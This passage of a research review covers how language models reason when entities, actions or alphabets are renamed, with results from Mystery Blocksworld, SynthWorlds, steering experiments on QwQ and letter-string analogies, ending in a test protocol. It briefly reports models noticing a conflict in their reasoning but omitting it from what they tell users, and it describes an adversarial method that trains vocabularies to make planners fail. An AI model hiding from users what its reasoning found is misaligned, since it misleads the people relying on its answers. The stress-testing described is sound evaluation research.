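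In MemoReason the prompt specifies which source to use, but people who give a chatbot a document by mistake may want it to object. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) gave five recent models questions on health, psychology and economics that the models could already answer, along with documents supporting a plausible wrong answer. The models usually adopted the document's answer, and only about a third of responses mentioned the conflict. Responses that mentioned it were much more likely to keep the correct answer. Gemini and two open-weight models often noted the conflict in their reasoning but left it out of the explanation to the user. A model could therefore score low on an anti-sense document because it noticed the falsehood and rejected it.

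### More reasoning, but the same gap

In short deductions, writing out the steps mostly closed GPT-4o's gap between commonsense and anti-sense questions. It didn't do so here. Tighidet and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-20B at three levels of reasoning effort:

| Effort | Real documents | Invented documents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90.75 | 87.65 | 3.10 |
| Medium | 94.25 | 89.90 | 4.35 |
| High | 92.67 | 88.31 | 4.36 |

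Medium effort removed 38% of the errors on real documents but only 18% of those on invented ones. High effort made both scores worse. The changes in the gap between the two scores are too small to distinguish from chance, so the safest conclusion is that extra effort did not close it.

The two OLMo models give a similar result. The Think version, which writes a chain of thought, beat the Instruct version by 15.0 points on reasoning questions about real documents and by 12.6 points on the invented ones.

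Writing out steps may help most when the hard part is following a rule. An odd deduction problem about cats states its rules in a few lines, and a model that writes them down can apply them one at a time. Written steps may help less when a model confuses one invented organisation with another, because it may write down the wrong one and reason correctly from there.

### Names in collections of linked facts

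*SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison from single documents to two collections of more than 6,000 linked pages. The collections have the same structure, but one is about real entities and the other about invented ones. One question for the real collection is who gave his name to the city where Ryan Reynolds was born (George Vancouver). The matching question for the invented collection replaces Reynolds with Derek Veylan, who comes from Metronis, a city named after Altheon Metronis. Without the pages, a model can answer only the real version. Letting models retrieve the pages raised their scores on both collections and sometimes narrowed the gap between the two, but did not remove it.

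Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?*, studied systems that look up facts in a knowledge graph, a database of entities and the relations between them. For their test, BRINK, they deleted a fact from the graph but kept others from which a system could infer it. For instance, they might delete the fact that Jaxon Bieber is Justin's brother but keep the facts that Jeremy Bieber is the father of both.

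The researchers usually replace names with random numbers, so that Barack Obama becomes 39. To test the effect, they compared the numbers with ordinary names and with official codes from Freebase, the database behind one of their graphs, where Obama is /m/02mjmr. Ordinary names raised F1 scores substantially, while the Freebase codes gave almost the same results as random numbers. Obama's code may well have been in a model's training data, but the model apparently couldn't use it to retrieve what it had learned about him.

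Zhou and colleagues plausibly take the benefit of names as a sign that the systems rely heavily on memorised knowledge. But a name, unlike a number, also shows whether something is a person, a city or a film. It may also help a system find the relevant facts, and about 70% of failures in BRINK came from not finding them. The systems used older language models, mainly Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5. Testing with invented names, as in SynthWorlds, would show how much of the benefit comes from knowing the particular entity.

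### What familiarity might do

Even if familiar names rarely supply the answer, they may make a document easier to follow. The passage about Velanthor also mentions the Tessarine Commonwealth, the Telvoran Conflict and Tarvien Molquesp, which are much easier to mix up than the Fourth Republic, the Algerian War and de Gaulle. Such confusion would explain why models got worse even at finding facts stated in the text.

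New names don't account for every drop in score. Tighidet and colleagues tested 400 questions whose answers stayed the same when they changed only the names or only the numbers and dates. OLMo 3 7B Instruct lost 3.8 points with new names but showed no clear loss with new numbers and dates. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B lost 4.5 points with new numbers and dates but showed no clear loss with new names. A model may therefore also read more reliably when a text contains the expected numbers and dates.

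Familiar names can also provide background knowledge. Someone who knows French history doesn't have to work out from the text that the Fifth Republic is a system of government and that it followed the Fourth. "Sovereign Pact Stability Council" conveys neither fact, so the rewriting removed some information along with the familiarity. Such knowledge should help most in open-ended inference, and among questions with changed answers, the drop was largest there for eight of the nine models.

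In OLMo 3 7B Think, whose training text is searchable, the researchers found no clear relationship between how common a document's names were in the training data and the size of the fall (a correlation of −0.10, with a 95% interval from −0.25 to 0.03). If familiarity comes from repeated exposure, documents with the most common names might be expected to show the biggest falls. But the researchers deliberately chose famous subjects, so even the least common names may have appeared often enough for the model to know them well.

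## Planning with renamed actions, and what happens inside the model

In a planning problem, the solver must find a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. The prompt defines every action, so renaming the actions removes nothing the solver needs. A program can check a proposed plan by carrying it out. Guessing almost never produces a working plan, so a score near zero means failure, unlike on a yes-or-no test, where guessing gets about half the answers right. Earlier language models lost nearly all their accuracy on these problems when the actions were renamed, but the best model in a comparison revised in 2026 lost only about 4 points.

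### Picking up a block and attacking an object

Blocksworld is an old puzzle about stacking blocks on a table with a hand that can hold one block at a time. The hand can pick up a block from the table, put it down, stack it on another block or unstack it. Each of these four actions has preconditions, which are facts that must be true beforehand, and effects, which are facts the action makes true or false.

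Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, published a collection of planning tests that includes renamed versions of Blocksworld. One version, Mystery Blocksworld, uses misleading English words, and another uses random strings. This is the action of picking up a block in both English vocabularies:

| | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| Action | pick up the block | attack the object |
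| Must be true before | the block is clear; the block is on the table; the hand is empty | province object; planet object; harmony |
| Becomes true | the hand is holding the block | pain object |
| Becomes false | the block is clear; the block is on the table; the hand is empty | province object; planet object; harmony |

Suppose that block C is on block A, block B is on the table, and the goal is a tower with B on A and A on C. The same six steps solve the problem in either vocabulary:

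| Step | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | unstack C from A | feast C from A |
| 2 | put down C | succumb C |
| 3 | pick up A | attack A |
| 4 | stack A on C | overcome A from C |
| 5 | pick up B | attack B |
| 6 | stack B on A | overcome B from A |

Mystery Blocksworld is closer to an anti-sense set than to a nonsense set, but it fits the category only loosely. Its rules are odd rather than false, because nobody has prior beliefs about whether one must have "planet" before attacking block A. Some of the rules even make a kind of sense, since attacking something ends harmony and causes pain.

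A symbolic planner, a program that searches for plans using only the formal rules, solves both versions equally well. Write s for the set of facts that are true now. An action a is possible if its preconditions pre(a) are all in s, and it leads to a new state s′:

- a is possible if pre(a) ⊆ s
- s′ = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a)

Here del(a) is the set of facts that action a makes false, and add(a) is the set it makes true. The planner only checks whether facts belong to sets. If a one-to-one renaming f replaces every name, f(pre(a)) is contained in f(s) exactly when pre(a) is contained in s, and the renamed action leads to f(s′). So a plan works if and only if the renamed plan does. In 1998, Drew McDermott added disguised problems to the International Planning Competition to check that the planners didn't depend on the subject matter.

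### From one problem in 600 to about half

The standard test has 600 problems with three to five blocks. The table shows the percentage that models solved without worked examples. The figures come from several papers by Valmeekam and Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University and from the group's online leaderboard, *LLMs and Planning*.

| System | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld | Random strings |
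|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35.0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.7 | 0.8 | not given |
| o1-preview | 97.8 | 52.8 | 37.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.1 | 43.3 | 25.8 |
| Fast Downward (symbolic planner) | 100 | 100 | 100 |

GPT-4's 0.2% is a single problem. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, concluded that its successes on ordinary Blocksworld probably came from pattern matching, because changing the names should not affect reasoning. They also took 50 problems from each version that GPT-4 had got wrong and had a program point out the errors in its plans, for up to 15 rounds. GPT-4 then solved 41 of the ordinary problems but only five of the renamed Mystery ones.

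They also gave 50 people one ordinary problem each, and 39 solved it. They didn't test people on Mystery Blocksworld, so we don't know how much the renaming would have lowered their success rate.

Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, gave GPT-4 the translation of every renamed term. GPT-4 could then have turned each problem back into ordinary Blocksworld, where it solves about 35% of problems, and translated its plans into the renamed terms. It solved 10%, so not knowing what the words stood for was only part of its difficulty.

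The same paper reported the first big improvement, from OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview. A follow-up, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024), found a similar drop on problems about delivering packages by truck and aeroplane. The model solved 94% of them with ordinary names and 52% with random strings.

In the table, o1-preview scores lower with random strings than with misleading words, but prompt format and prior exposure may account for some of the difference. The researchers rewrote its random-string prompts in a more formal style, and the Mystery vocabulary had been public since 2022, so o1-preview may have seen it in training.

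### Larger problems and newer models

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp generated 360 new, much harder problems for *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025, revised 2026). The problems cover eight domains (types of problem), including Blocksworld with up to 477 blocks. In the renamed versions, random strings replaced all the names. The table shows how many problems each system solved.

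| System | Ordinary names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (symbolic planner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro beat a competition-winning planner on the ordinary problems and nearly matched it on the renamed ones, but the planner was limited to one processor core and 30 minutes per problem. Gemini solved 14 fewer renamed problems than ordinary ones, a drop of 3.9 percentage points. The published counts don't show which problems it solved in each version, so we can't tell whether a drop this small is more than chance.

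Gemini also wrote much longer chains of thought for the renamed problems, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens. Some of the remaining gap may be due to Gemini running out of tokens.

Gemini's written reasoning showed that it often recognised the original problem despite the renaming. For example, it identified Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, from the structure alone. It consistently recognised four of the eight domains, including Blocksworld, and never recognised the other four. By the published counts, it fell from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the others, a loss of seven in each. It should have lost more in the domains it didn't recognise if its success depended on recognising familiar problems, so recognition doesn't seem to have helped it much.

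Names chosen to confuse a model can still do a lot of damage. Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, trained a small Llama model to invent new vocabularies, rewarding it when a DeepSeek model failed to solve the renamed problem. It earned more if the new names were far in meaning from the originals. A solver confirmed that every problem still had a solution. These are the percentages of Blocksworld problems solved without examples or feedback:

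| Names | DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 89 | 92 |
| Random English words | 56 | 44 |
| Chosen by Llama before training | 55 | 72 |
| Chosen by Llama after training | 33 | 40 |

On a simpler task, finding a key and unlocking a door, the trained vocabularies cut DeepSeek-R1's success from 83% to 14%. These vocabularies are close to worst cases because the training selected names that caused failures. On Blocksworld, they were hardly worse for o4-mini than random words, so part of the effect may be specific to DeepSeek's models.

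Obadinma and Zhu then asked DeepSeek-R1 to work out what each name stood for. It got most of them right, even in the vocabularies where it had planned poorly, and it planned well once its own translations replaced the names. So it could decode the names when asked, but it often failed when it had to decode and plan at the same time. It also corrected itself less often in the Blocksworld vocabularies that caused the most failures, using expressions such as "wait" about 43 times per answer, compared with 68 in those that caused the fewest.

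Renaming only some of the words can also lower performance. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) replaced a growing share of the words for facts in Blocksworld. A language model's success rate fell from 67.5% with none replaced to 40.0% with all replaced. The model always attempted a plan, but more of its plans contained badly formed or impossible actions.

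### Twenty vocabularies for one puzzle

Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, studied QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion weights. They used 300 puzzles with four blocks each. QwQ solved 96% of them with ordinary names. They then tested it on the original Mystery vocabulary and 19 others, ten of which appear here:

| Pick up | Put down | Stack | Unstack | Accuracy (%) |
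|---|---|---|---|---|
| open | close | connect | disconnect | 5 |
| plant | harvest | nurture | prune | 5 |
| release | grasp | separate | combine | 7 |
| prosecute | acquit | testify | appeal | 14 |
| chop | serve | season | taste | 27 |
| flixate | grample | chonder | sprill | 29 |
| attack | succumb | overcome | feast | 33 |
| illuminate | silence | distill | divest | 47 |
| whisper | banish | entangle | unmask | 48 |
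| tltezi | jchntg | deesdu | xavirm | 65 |

Excluding the random strings in the last row, QwQ's accuracy ranges from 5% to 48% (the paper's text gives the top as 47%). A 43-point difference is far too large to be chance, even if each score came from only 100 puzzles. A fair test needs several vocabularies, because someone who tried only one could have concluded that QwQ solves very few of the puzzles or that it solves about half.

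Kharlapenko and colleagues think that vocabularies are hardest when the words belong together, because their usual meanings are then difficult for the model to override. Gardening, for example, has a usual order of events that differs from the order of a Blocksworld plan. The third row has the clearest conflict, since "release" means picking up and "grasp" means putting down. But the cooking vocabulary is as coherent as the gardening one, and QwQ scored 27% on it, slightly above its average of 25% for the 14 English vocabularies in the main experiments. Coherence may matter less than whether the usual meanings suggest a wrong move.

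The two meaningless vocabularies gave very different results. With nonce words such as "flixate", QwQ did slightly worse than with "attack" and "feast". With random strings, it identified the puzzle as Blocksworld, translated the terms back and planned with the familiar ones. Its chains of thought were about 2,000 tokens long, compared with 15,000 to 20,000 for the other renamed versions. Kharlapenko and colleagues suspect that QwQ's training data included some version of Mystery Blocksworld. They did not see QwQ identify the puzzle in its reasoning about the other vocabularies.

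A model can therefore score high on a nonsense set because it recognizes the original puzzle despite the new words. The 65% isn't comparable with the 29%, since QwQ was solving a familiar puzzle in the first case and apparently an unfamiliar one in the second. Some of the lower scores may also be due to the limit of 24,576 tokens per attempt, which would cut off the longest chains of thought.

Other experiments differ on which meaningless labels are easiest. In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026), models had to work out the state of a game several moves ahead from its rules. Dictionary words were the hardest replacements and random strings the easiest. *Lomekwi* (2026) describes a game in which random strings were too awkward for Claude Opus to handle reliably, and single letters worked best. Nonce words such as "skond" were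 harmful because they led Claude to imagine a fantasy game with a "masterglyph" and a "rune-sphere", neither of which existed.

### How "attack" comes to mean picking up

QwQ solves a third of the original Mystery puzzles. Kharlapenko and colleagues examined the model's hidden states to find out how it treats a word like "attack" while solving them. At each layer, or stage of processing, a language model represents every token as a vector, a long list of numbers that depends on the token and the text before it. The vector for "attack" can therefore change each time the word appears in the chain of thought.

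They measured the change in three steps:

- Every 200 tokens, they found the recent mentions of an action's name and averaged their vectors over many chains of thought. Call the result r(a) for action a.
- They subtracted the average for all four actions, which leaves what distinguishes this action from the others: c(a) = r(a) − mean of r over the actions.
- They averaged c(a) over the different vocabularies. This should cancel whatever is peculiar to "attack", "illuminate" or "swim" and leave what these names for picking up have in common.

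They compared vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

As QwQ reasoned, its vectors for the same action in different vocabularies became more similar. The similarity levelled off after about 7,000 tokens, around the time QwQ usually moved from examining single actions to combining them into plans. Vectors for different actions stayed further apart. In the deeper layers, the vectors grouped by what the actions did, regardless of their names.

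There is evidence that QwQ was not simply translating "attack" into "pick up" without writing this down. If it had been, its vector for "attack" should have resembled the one for "pick up" in an ordinary puzzle from the start. But the resemblance was close to zero early in the ordinary chains of thought and grew as they went on. Even the familiar words seem to take on a more specific role during the puzzle, and the renamed words move towards the same role. Accuracy scores alone could not have provided this evidence.

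However, the change in the vectors can't explain why QwQ plans better than other models. When the researchers fed QwQ's chains of thought to Qwen2.5-32B, the base model it was trained from, the vectors changed in much the same way, only slightly more slowly. Yet Qwen2.5-32B solved none of the Mystery puzzles on its own. A distilled DeepSeek-R1 with 32 billion weights showed the same convergence but solved only 8%. Kharlapenko and colleagues conclude that language models generally adapt in this way, and that reasoning models benefit because they write enough text for it to happen.

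### Changing the vectors to change the answer

A vector could change during reasoning without affecting the answer. To test this, the researchers used steering, which means altering a model's hidden states while it runs. They took the vectors that QwQ had developed after about 7,000 tokens on puzzles it solved, and mixed them into its reasoning on 100 other puzzles between tokens 1,500 and 2,500. At one chosen layer, each mention of an action or a fact received the new vector

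h′ = ⅔h + ⅓v

where h is the original vector and v the one from later in the reasoning. They then rescaled h′ to the length of h. If the later vectors contain something useful about the puzzle, QwQ should solve more puzzles after receiving them early.

The vectors improved accuracy on the puzzles, but only slightly. The researchers tested vectors from the same vocabulary and vectors averaged over all the vocabularies, each at four layers. Three of the eight combinations gave statistically significant gains, of 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points. None would remain significant after a standard correction for running eight tests. Random vectors at one of the same layers lowered accuracy by 0.4 points, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

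The paper's overview reports a larger increase, from 33% to 43%, on the original Mystery vocabulary. That is the best result from four layers, for a vocabulary where the effect was among the largest. Picking the best of several noisy results tends to exaggerate an effect, so the averages are a better guide.

Two further experiments support this. In the first, subtracting the adapted vectors lowered accuracy by 2.3 to 2.9 points more than subtracting the same vectors assigned to the wrong actions. In the second, the researchers replaced the renamed words' vectors between tokens 2,000 and 4,000 with vectors built from the average over all vocabularies. QwQ did better when each action got its own average vector than when the vectors were shuffled. But it kept reasonable accuracy even when a single vector was used for all four actions, so it can evidently recover much of what it needs from the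 rest of the text.

In the later layers, however, adding vectors that belonged to the wrong actions raised accuracy about as much as adding the right ones. Kharlapenko and colleagues suggest that all the action vectors share some useful information about the puzzle. If so, part of the gain from steering doesn't depend on linking "attack" with picking up. They tested this on fewer vocabularies and layers and call the test exploratory.

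Even random vectors helped at the earliest layers. The researchers think the noise disrupted the words' usual meanings, which would fit the low scores for gardening and for "release" and "grasp". They didn't report whether the vectors converged more slowly in those vocabularies, or whether they converged less completely on puzzles that QwQ failed. Either finding would connect the internal changes to the 43-point range in accuracy much more directly than a gain of one or two points does.

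Steering raised accuracy in QwQ but brought no noticeable improvement in the base model, which couldn't handle such long chains of thought. Outsiders can't repeat the experiments on closed models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which may process renamed actions differently. Blocksworld also suits this kind of adaptation unusually well, because it has just four actions and QwQ mentions them repeatedly over thousands of tokens. Kharlapenko and colleagues expect similar results in other puzzles with a fixed set of actions, such as the Towers of Hanoi, but haven't tested any. A syllogism about invented creatures mentions each creature only twice, and a model that answers it immediately has no chain of thought in which their meanings could develop.

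## Other reasons why accuracy falls, and how to control for them

A rewritten question can be harder than the original for reasons unrelated to inference. The rewriting may have removed a fact that the answer depends on, introduced an undefined word, or added work such as counting. Any of these can cause a large drop in accuracy, but researchers can test for each separately.

### Facts that disappear with the names

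In a privacy study, *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026) tested five models on eleven benchmarks, using both the original texts and versions with names, places and amounts replaced by numbered placeholders. For example, "London" became "LOC-1" throughout a text.

One question asks when a solar eclipse occurs, and the right answer is when the Moon blocks the Earth from the Sun. With "Earth" and "Sun" hidden, that option has the Moon blocking LOC-1 from LOC-2. A model that had answered the original question correctly now chose the option in which LOC-1's shadow falls on LOC-2. Deußer and colleagues comment that hiding key names can make the right answer impossible to identify. Here it is only harder to identify, because "Moon" is still there and the same option is correct whichever placeholder stands for the Earth.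 But unlike in the original question, the model has to guess which two bodies are hidden.

A question about exchange rates is a clearer example. The euro traded at $1.36 yesterday and trades at $1.40 today, so it has risen. Once placeholders replace both amounts, the question has no answer because nothing shows which amount is larger. The model said that the euro had fallen. Adding a premise that the second amount is larger would have made the question answerable.

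The type of placeholder also affects accuracy. On a set of long reasoning stories, GPT-4o mini scored 0.70 with numbered placeholders, 0.58 with category labels such as "CITY", and 0.52 when a single marker replaced everything. The last two methods can give different people the same label, which breaks the rule that a renaming must be one-to-one. Telling the model that its text was anonymised doesn't restore missing facts, and it made no clear difference on the three benchmarks where the researchers tried it.

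To check that a rewritten question can still be answered, a solver, or a person who hasn't seen the original, can try to answer it from the rewritten text alone. The scoring needs checking as well. In one medical question, placeholders hid three of the four options and the model leaned towards the fourth. Its answer got full marks, although the printed answer key gives one of the hidden options.

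Researchers should also delete the premises from the original questions, to see how much of the original score depended on them. Mehrafarin, Eshghi and Konstas (2024) did this in *Reasoning or a Semblance of it?*, using science questions that each come with two facts. The larger of their two LLaMA 2 models got 55% right without the facts, and 90% with the facts and worked examples of the deduction. Flan-T5, whose training data included this dataset, got 79% and 97% in the same two conditions. It also got about 95% with either fact alone, although the deduction needs both.

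Mehrafarin and colleagues point out that rewriting can also remove cues about the type of answer needed. A model may answer a question that begins with "when" simply by picking out a date. If a random string replaces the date, accuracy may fall because nothing marks the string as a date. Using a different date, or a label such as "DATE-1", keeps that cue.

### Words that the model must first learn

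*DecompSR* (McPheat, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning about positions on a grid. The model reads a story in which, for example, XU is to the right of and below XJX, and chooses one of eight directions to describe where one point is relative to another. In longer stories, it must combine several such statements. In the nonsense version, invented words replace the direction words. The prompt doesn't define them, but it includes five worked examples in which a nonsense story is followed by the same story in English.

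| Steps | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, nonsense | o4-mini, English | o4-mini, nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.26 |

McPheat and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o can't systematically understand the new words and combine them. The one-step results support only the claim about understanding. One-step problems require no combining, so a model that knew what the words meant would solve nearly all of them, as both models did in English. For o4-mini, the nonsense words cut accuracy roughly in half at every problem length, as we would expect if nearly all of the drop came from not knowing the words.

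The worked examples also use the words inconsistently, so even a careful learner would have been unsure of some answers. The 25 pairs of sentences use eight nonsense words, two for each of the four basic directions, and at least three of the pairs contradict the others. "Voure" usually means "right", but in one pair it translates the six o'clock position, which is below. "Meanion" means "below" and "unclust" means "left", yet "meanion unclust" once translates "over". "Picited" means "above" in one example and "north-east" in another.

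Giving the points themselves nonsense names made little difference. A model only has to match such a name to its earlier uses, but it has to interpret "voure" as the correct direction.

A fairer test would define each word and check it with a one-step question before asking longer ones. But if the prompt defines "voure" as "to the right of", a model can translate the whole story into English and reason in familiar terms. The renamed planning problems avoid this by stating what each action requires and changes. For directions, a designer could give rules, such as "if A is at B's voure, then B is at A's unclust", and ask only questions whose answers follow from the rules.

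### Strings that are hard to read

Language models read text as tokens, and a random string such as "lnqgv" may break into several. In *Large Language Models are In-Context Semantic Reasoners rather than Symbolic Reasoners*, Tang and colleagues suggest that this makes it hard for a model to treat the string as one word. To check, they also tried meaningless strings that form a single token.

The single-token strings didn't improve accuracy. With step-by-step reasoning on one family tree, ChatGPT scored 57.0% with names like r1, 54.4% with random letters and 53.2% with single tokens. These scores are so close to guessing, and to each other, that they provide little evidence about the effect of tokens. The misreadings described earlier are more informative, because they happened with single tokens too. For example, ChatGPT rejected a statement about the relation "icers" because David was "not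 an ice skater".

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, used pronounceable nonsense words of four or five letters to reduce tokenization problems. Gemini 1.5 Flash could readily draw inferences about these words. But in a very long prompt full of facts about fictional celebrities, its accuracy dropped significantly when nonsense words replaced names like Daphne Barrington. Because the celebrities were fictional, the drop can't be explained by the loss of facts learned in training. The researchers conjecture that a model uses a long prompt less effectively when it has little prior sense of the words in it.

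The choice of ordinary names can also affect accuracy. Goodarzi, Kagita and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of Named Entity Replacements for In-Context Learning*, changed first names in worked examples, in test questions, or in both. In one case, changing Jason to Douglas in an example about lollipops corrected the model's answer to a question about a bakery. Across several tasks, the choice of names changed accuracy by between −2.7 and +8.0 points. Neither the names' frequency, their length in tokens, nor how predictable they made the prompt explained the differences.

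Matching token counts is therefore not enough. A designer should also use several sets of names, as the twenty Blocksworld vocabularies showed. These should include pronounceable words, single letters and random strings. If accuracy falls with only one of these types, the strings themselves are a more likely cause than the loss of meaning.

### Answering from the premises or from the world

A model that answers "no" to the anti-sense question about the mouse chasing the cat may have failed to apply the rule, or it may have treated the question as one about real cats. Many of the preschoolers in the 1984 experiment seem to have made the second mistake.

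An explicit instruction helps to separate the two. Lampinen and colleagues asked a model to list everything that follows from sentences like "trillips are taller than zax", and told it to use only logic and language, "regardless of whether the entities in question actually exist".

Sentences beginning with "if" can have a similar effect. Li, Yu and Ettinger (2023), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, found that five older models could consistently set aside real-world knowledge in counterfactual scenarios, but most of them seemed to do so largely by relying on simple word cues. A model given "If lions ate only plants, zoos would feed them…" might continue with "hay" because "plants" is nearby, without understanding the supposition. A correct answer to one such item is therefore weak evidence that the instruction worked.

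A better check is to ask each anti-sense question twice, once with an instruction to accept the premises and once with an instruction to say what is true in the real world. A model that answers "yes" to the first and "no" to the second distinguishes between the two instructions. If it answers "no" to both but gets the nonsense version right, it can apply the rule, and what it has learned about cats is probably causing the error.

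### Analogies in a scrambled alphabet

The longest argument about extra demands concerns puzzles called letter-string analogies. If "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", what should "i j k l" change to? Most people answer "i j k m". In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 scored above the average of 57 students on most types of these puzzles, and took this as evidence that it could reason by analogy.

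Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, suspected that GPT-3 had seen similar puzzles in training. They scrambled the alphabet, and in some puzzles they moved letters by two places instead of one. GPT-3 then did much worse than people on five of the six puzzle types.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, varied how unfamiliar the alphabet was. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, or replaced the letters with symbols, and printed the new order in the prompt. On the simplest puzzles, people averaged 75.4% across all alphabets, GPT-3 48.8% and GPT-4 45.2%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models got sharply worse as the alphabets became less familiar. On the hardest puzzles, people and models did badly with every alphabet, so those puzzles couldn't reveal much of a gap.

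In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that the scrambled puzzles also require counting, because a solver has to convert each letter into its position in the new alphabet, and that language models are known to count badly. When they let GPT-4 write and run code to find the positions, it solved 40 of 60 puzzles with one-place steps and 30 of 60 with two-place steps, which was not significantly different from people's accuracy. Without code, it did significantly worse than people.

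The details give this explanation some support. GPT-4 solved one of ten puzzles in which it had to extend a sequence by a two-place step, and that was the only one where it had used code to measure the step.

But the two versions of GPT-4 differed in more than access to code. The version without code was prompted to give only the answer, while the version with code usually wrote out its reasoning at length. Writing out the steps might have produced much of the improvement by itself. To find out, Webb and colleagues would have needed a third version that wrote out its steps but couldn't run code. They would also have needed to test code on the ordinary alphabet, because if code helped equally with both alphabets, it wouldn't explain the gap between them.

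Lewis and Mitchell deny that the puzzles require counting. To continue "b f z", a solver only has to find the letter after "z" in the printed alphabet, and needn't know that "b" is the sixth letter. This seems right for one-place steps, but two-place steps do require counting, though only to two. Code also helped little with some types of puzzle. GPT-4 solved none of the 20 puzzles that involved repairing a sequence with one wrong letter, and only six of the 20 that involved sorting letters.

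Some of those failures may be due to the scoring. In one puzzle, "x k l y w" changes to "x y l k w", and the solver must change "h r q a j" in the same way. The official answer, "j r q a h", comes from sorting the letters by the new alphabet. But the example also fits the rule "swap the second and fourth letters", which gives "h a q r j". Webb and colleagues found that 23 of GPT-4's 50 wrong answers followed a valid alternative rule, including all ten of its answers to the repair puzzles with two-place steps. People's wrong answers followed such rules at a similar rate.

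In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (November 2026), Long, Xu and Parhi gave each of five recent models 1,200 puzzles in a scrambled alphabet. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Model | One-place steps | Two-place steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 99.17 | 97.33 |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.50 | 85.33 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.67 | 76.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.33 | 62.67 |
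| GLM-5.3 | 58.67 | 29.50 |

People scored 51.5% on the two-place puzzles in the study by Webb and colleagues. GPT-5.4 is so accurate that the scrambled alphabet can hardly be lowering its score. It scored 89.33% on the one-place puzzles with low reasoning effort, so more reasoning removed most of the errors it made there.

The weaker models' results are harder to interpret, because Long and colleagues didn't test the ordinary alphabet. On two-place repair puzzles, Qwen got 3% right and GLM 7%. Every wrong answer GPT-4 had given on these puzzles followed another valid rule. Exact matching would count such answers as failures, so someone should read Qwen's and GLM's wrong answers before attributing the low scores to the scrambled alphabet. The test also used only one scrambled alphabet.

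### Checking that a model has understood the change

A model may also fail because it ignored the altered rules and answered as if nothing had changed. Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, introduced "counterfactual comprehension checks" to detect this. A check is a much easier question about the same altered world. If g(x) is the right answer to an easy question x, the check needs

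g(x) in the altered world ≠ g(x) in the ordinary world

For a test of addition in base 9, the check was to ask for the next whole number after a given one. In base 9, which has no digit 9, the number after 18 is 20. A model still working in base 10 would say 19. Asking for the number after 12 would be useless, because the answer is 13 in both bases.

Lewis and Mitchell adapted this for their alphabets by asking which letter comes just after or just before another. They reported the results separately for letters that had moved, the only ones that can show whether a model is using the new order. For those letters, GPT-4 got 100% of the "after" questions and 97% of the "before" questions right. GPT-3.5 got only 75% of the "before" questions right, so some of its failures on the puzzles may have come from misreading the alphabet.

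Misreading is a poor explanation for GPT-4's low accuracy. If a puzzle needed ten independent look-ups, each with a 97% chance of success, all ten would succeed about 74% of the time, far above GPT-4's 45.2% accuracy on the simplest puzzles. But this assumes that a look-up is as reliable during a puzzle as it is on its own, which Obadinma and Zhu's planning experiments give reason to doubt. A model that passes a comprehension check knows the new rules but may still be overloaded when it has to apply them in a puzzle.

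Changing a question's layout can also lower accuracy more than changing its symbols. Lewis and Mitchell used grids of digits with one blank cell, normally at the bottom right. When they replaced the digits with symbols, GPT-4's accuracy barely changed, going from 81.0% to 79.2%. When they kept the digits and moved the blank, its accuracy fell to 47.7%, even though it had correctly located the blank in all nine positions. People did slightly better than before. A language model writes text from beginning to end, so it may be better at completing a pattern in the last cell. An experimenter who changed the symbols and the layout together could have attributed a fall of about 33 points to the loss of meaning, when the layout caused nearly all of it.

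### A test protocol

The steps below combine these controls with some from earlier experiments. Every step should use the same model, settings and tools for all versions of the questions. If a model fails the second or third step, its results on the longer questions aren't evidence about inference and should go in a separate column.

| Step | Explanation it helps to exclude |
|---|---|
| Have a solver, or a person who hasn't seen the original, answer from the rewritten text alone. | The rewriting removed a necessary fact or changed the right answer. |
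| Define every new word and test each one in a one-step question. | The model never learned the vocabulary. |
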